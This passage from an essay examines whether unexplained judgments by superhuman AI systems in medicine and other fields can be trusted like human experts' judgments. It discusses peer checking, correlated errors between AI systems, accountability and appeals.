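Whether the double standard is justified depends on what makes an expert's unexplained judgment acceptable. It is acceptable partly because other experts can disagree with her. A radiologist's colleague can look at the same scan and say that she is wrong. Radiologists could also disagree with a superhuman system, but they would usually be mistaken, and there would be no responsible body of equals to judge its practice. Human peers may also lose some of their skill by relying on AI. Chuma and colleagues cite a 2025 study of experienced doctors who look for growths in the colon. After a few months of routine AI assistance, the doctors found fewer growths when they worked without it.

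An expert also shares much of her training and perception with the people around her. The nurse who stopped her patient from walking could have told a colleague to look at the patient's eyes. But when a system identifies a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, it uses features that eye doctors didn't know were there, so they couldn't check its answer by looking. People who share perceptions can also share prejudices, and another bank employee would have the same prejudice against the unshaven applicant.

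Colleagues know roughly when a doctor is likely to make a mistake, such as at the end of a night shift or when a disease is rare. An AI system can make mistakes where nobody would think to check. In the Monty Hall problem, a game show contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with no prize behind it. She is more likely to win if she switches to the remaining door. But if the doors were glass and she could see the prize behind her own, she should keep it. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, describe how language models can miss small changes like this because people have written so much about the usual answer. ChatGPT failed one variation of the problem in 2023, and language models were solving it about a year later. Collins and Thorne think they improved because people had written about the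 variation or corrected the models by hand, not because the models had become better at reasoning. Whatever the cause, a hospital that knew only a system's average accuracy wouldn't know which patients needed a second look.

A doctor who harms her patients can also be sued or lose her licence. A hospital can stop using an AI system, and its maker can pay compensation, but the threat of either won't make the system more careful. But a company can correct an error in every copy of a system at once, while a medical board has to deal with doctors one at a time. Cheon argues that being trustworthy takes competence and a willingness to respond to the people who rely on you. A device can have only the competence, so the people and institutions around it have to provide the rest. That seems right, and it means that an AI delegate needs named people who will answer for its decisions.

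One doctor's mistakes affect only her own patients. Suppose every radiologist in a country misreads one scan in a thousand, but they tend to misread different ones. A patient who suspects a mistake can ask another radiologist. If a single system with the same error rate read every scan, the same number of patients would suffer, but asking it again wouldn't help them. Similarly, an applicant rejected by one bank can try another, unless all the banks use the same system. But investigators can find a pattern more easily in a million decisions by one system than in a few hundred by each of thousands of doctors.

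### Knowing what to ignore

Experts also belong to a community that shares collective tacit knowledge. Collins once sent a small group of physicists a paper by a physics professor that attacked the usual design of gravitational-wave detectors. One of them remarked that the man knew how to write a scientific paper, but they chose not to study it further. They had never heard of the author or the journal, and the paper looked to them like a typical attack on the theory of relativity. One added that he knew about "the risk in missing an unknown Einstein".

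Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make these choices largely by talking to one another in small, closed groups. Language models learn from written texts, and to an outsider a fringe journal can look like a normal one. A model that could listen to the conversations might pick up more, but Collins spent 45 years among these physicists and still thinks he lacks something they gained from general training in physics.

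This is persuasive about knowledge that people haven't yet written down, but it is less clear how much of that knowledge a model needs. When Collins and Thorne asked 18 language models whether vaccines cause autism, all of them correctly said no, since scientists have settled that question in print. A few months after their paper was accepted, a model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which almost every expert had believed. That is hard to reconcile with their claim that language models aren't capable of original thought at the level of a PhD. However, mathematicians could check the proof without knowing whom to trust. A delegate in a hospital would also have to judge things like whether a family that says "do whatever you think best" means it, and people learn that mostly by living among other people.

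### Can AI systems check one another?

Other AI systems might be able to act as a superhuman system's peers if people can't. Ross thinks agreement between several systems with different designs and training data may be the best available evidence that an opaque system is trustworthy. She adds that it isn't clear whether enough different systems exist.

How much their agreement is worth depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose that two systems answer a yes-or-no question about each scan, such as whether it shows a tumour, and that each is wrong a proportion e of the time. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both are wrong about the same scan is

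e² + ρe(1 − e)

The table shows what this means for 10,000 scans if each system gets 2% of them wrong, or 200 scans.

| Correlation between errors | Scans both get wrong | First system's errors that the second contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4 | 196 |
| 0.2 | 43 | 157 |
| 0.5 | 102 | 98 |
| 1 (identical) | 200 | 0 |

Copies of one model are close to the last row. They have learned the same things from the same data, so a thousand copies that agree provide hardly more evidence than one. Running a model several times can catch errors that vary between runs, but not errors it has learned. Models from different companies may be only somewhat better, because they learn from many of the same texts and images. A hospital can estimate the correlation by testing both systems on old scans with known diagnoses.

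The second system should also give its answer before it receives the first one's. Otherwise it might go along with the first, as the fingerprint examiners may have done in the Mayfield case.

Ross suggests that laypeople should follow a large majority of experts, but when AI systems disagree, a majority means little if most of its members are near-copies. If the disagreement is about a scan, the sensible response is often another test, such as a biopsy. A planning authority has no comparable test when its systems disagree about a housing development, so people would have to decide, probably without understanding how either system reached its conclusion. Peers also argue about standards, such as whether doctors should perform an operation at all. AI systems could take part in that argument, but patients would have good reason to object if no people did.

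### Advice and final decisions

These problems are less serious when an AI system only advises. In an example of Cheon's, a system predicts that a patient has skin cancer without giving reasons. Her doctor doesn't know when the system is reliable, so she has little basis for following or overruling it. But the doctor may not need reasons for this particular prediction. If she knows that the system does badly with blurred photographs, she can take a sharper one, and she can order a biopsy in any case. Unexplained advice is tolerable if the person receiving it can check it in some other way. If that person can't check it and always follows it, the system is in effect making the decision.

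An AI delegate whose decisions can't be appealed is much harder to defend by pointing to what we accept from people. Juries may be the closest human example, since they usually don't give reasons. But a jury is several ordinary people who must all or mostly agree, and it decides only one case, while a superhuman delegate might decide every case of its kind in the country. Even Zerilli and colleagues, who want equal treatment for AI, say that appealing a decision requires knowing the grounds for it.

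A good record is a reason to give a delegate more authority where someone can count its mistakes. But the record is evidence only about the version that produced it, and only for the kinds of cases that version has handled.

People could still hear appeals against a delegate with a very good record, as long as they stick to questions they can answer. A father who can't read a scan may be able to show that the hospital mixed up his daughter's scan with another child's. A patient's family can also dispute the delegate's value judgments. Whoever hears such an appeal needs the authority to change the decision, but doesn't need to read scans better than the delegate.
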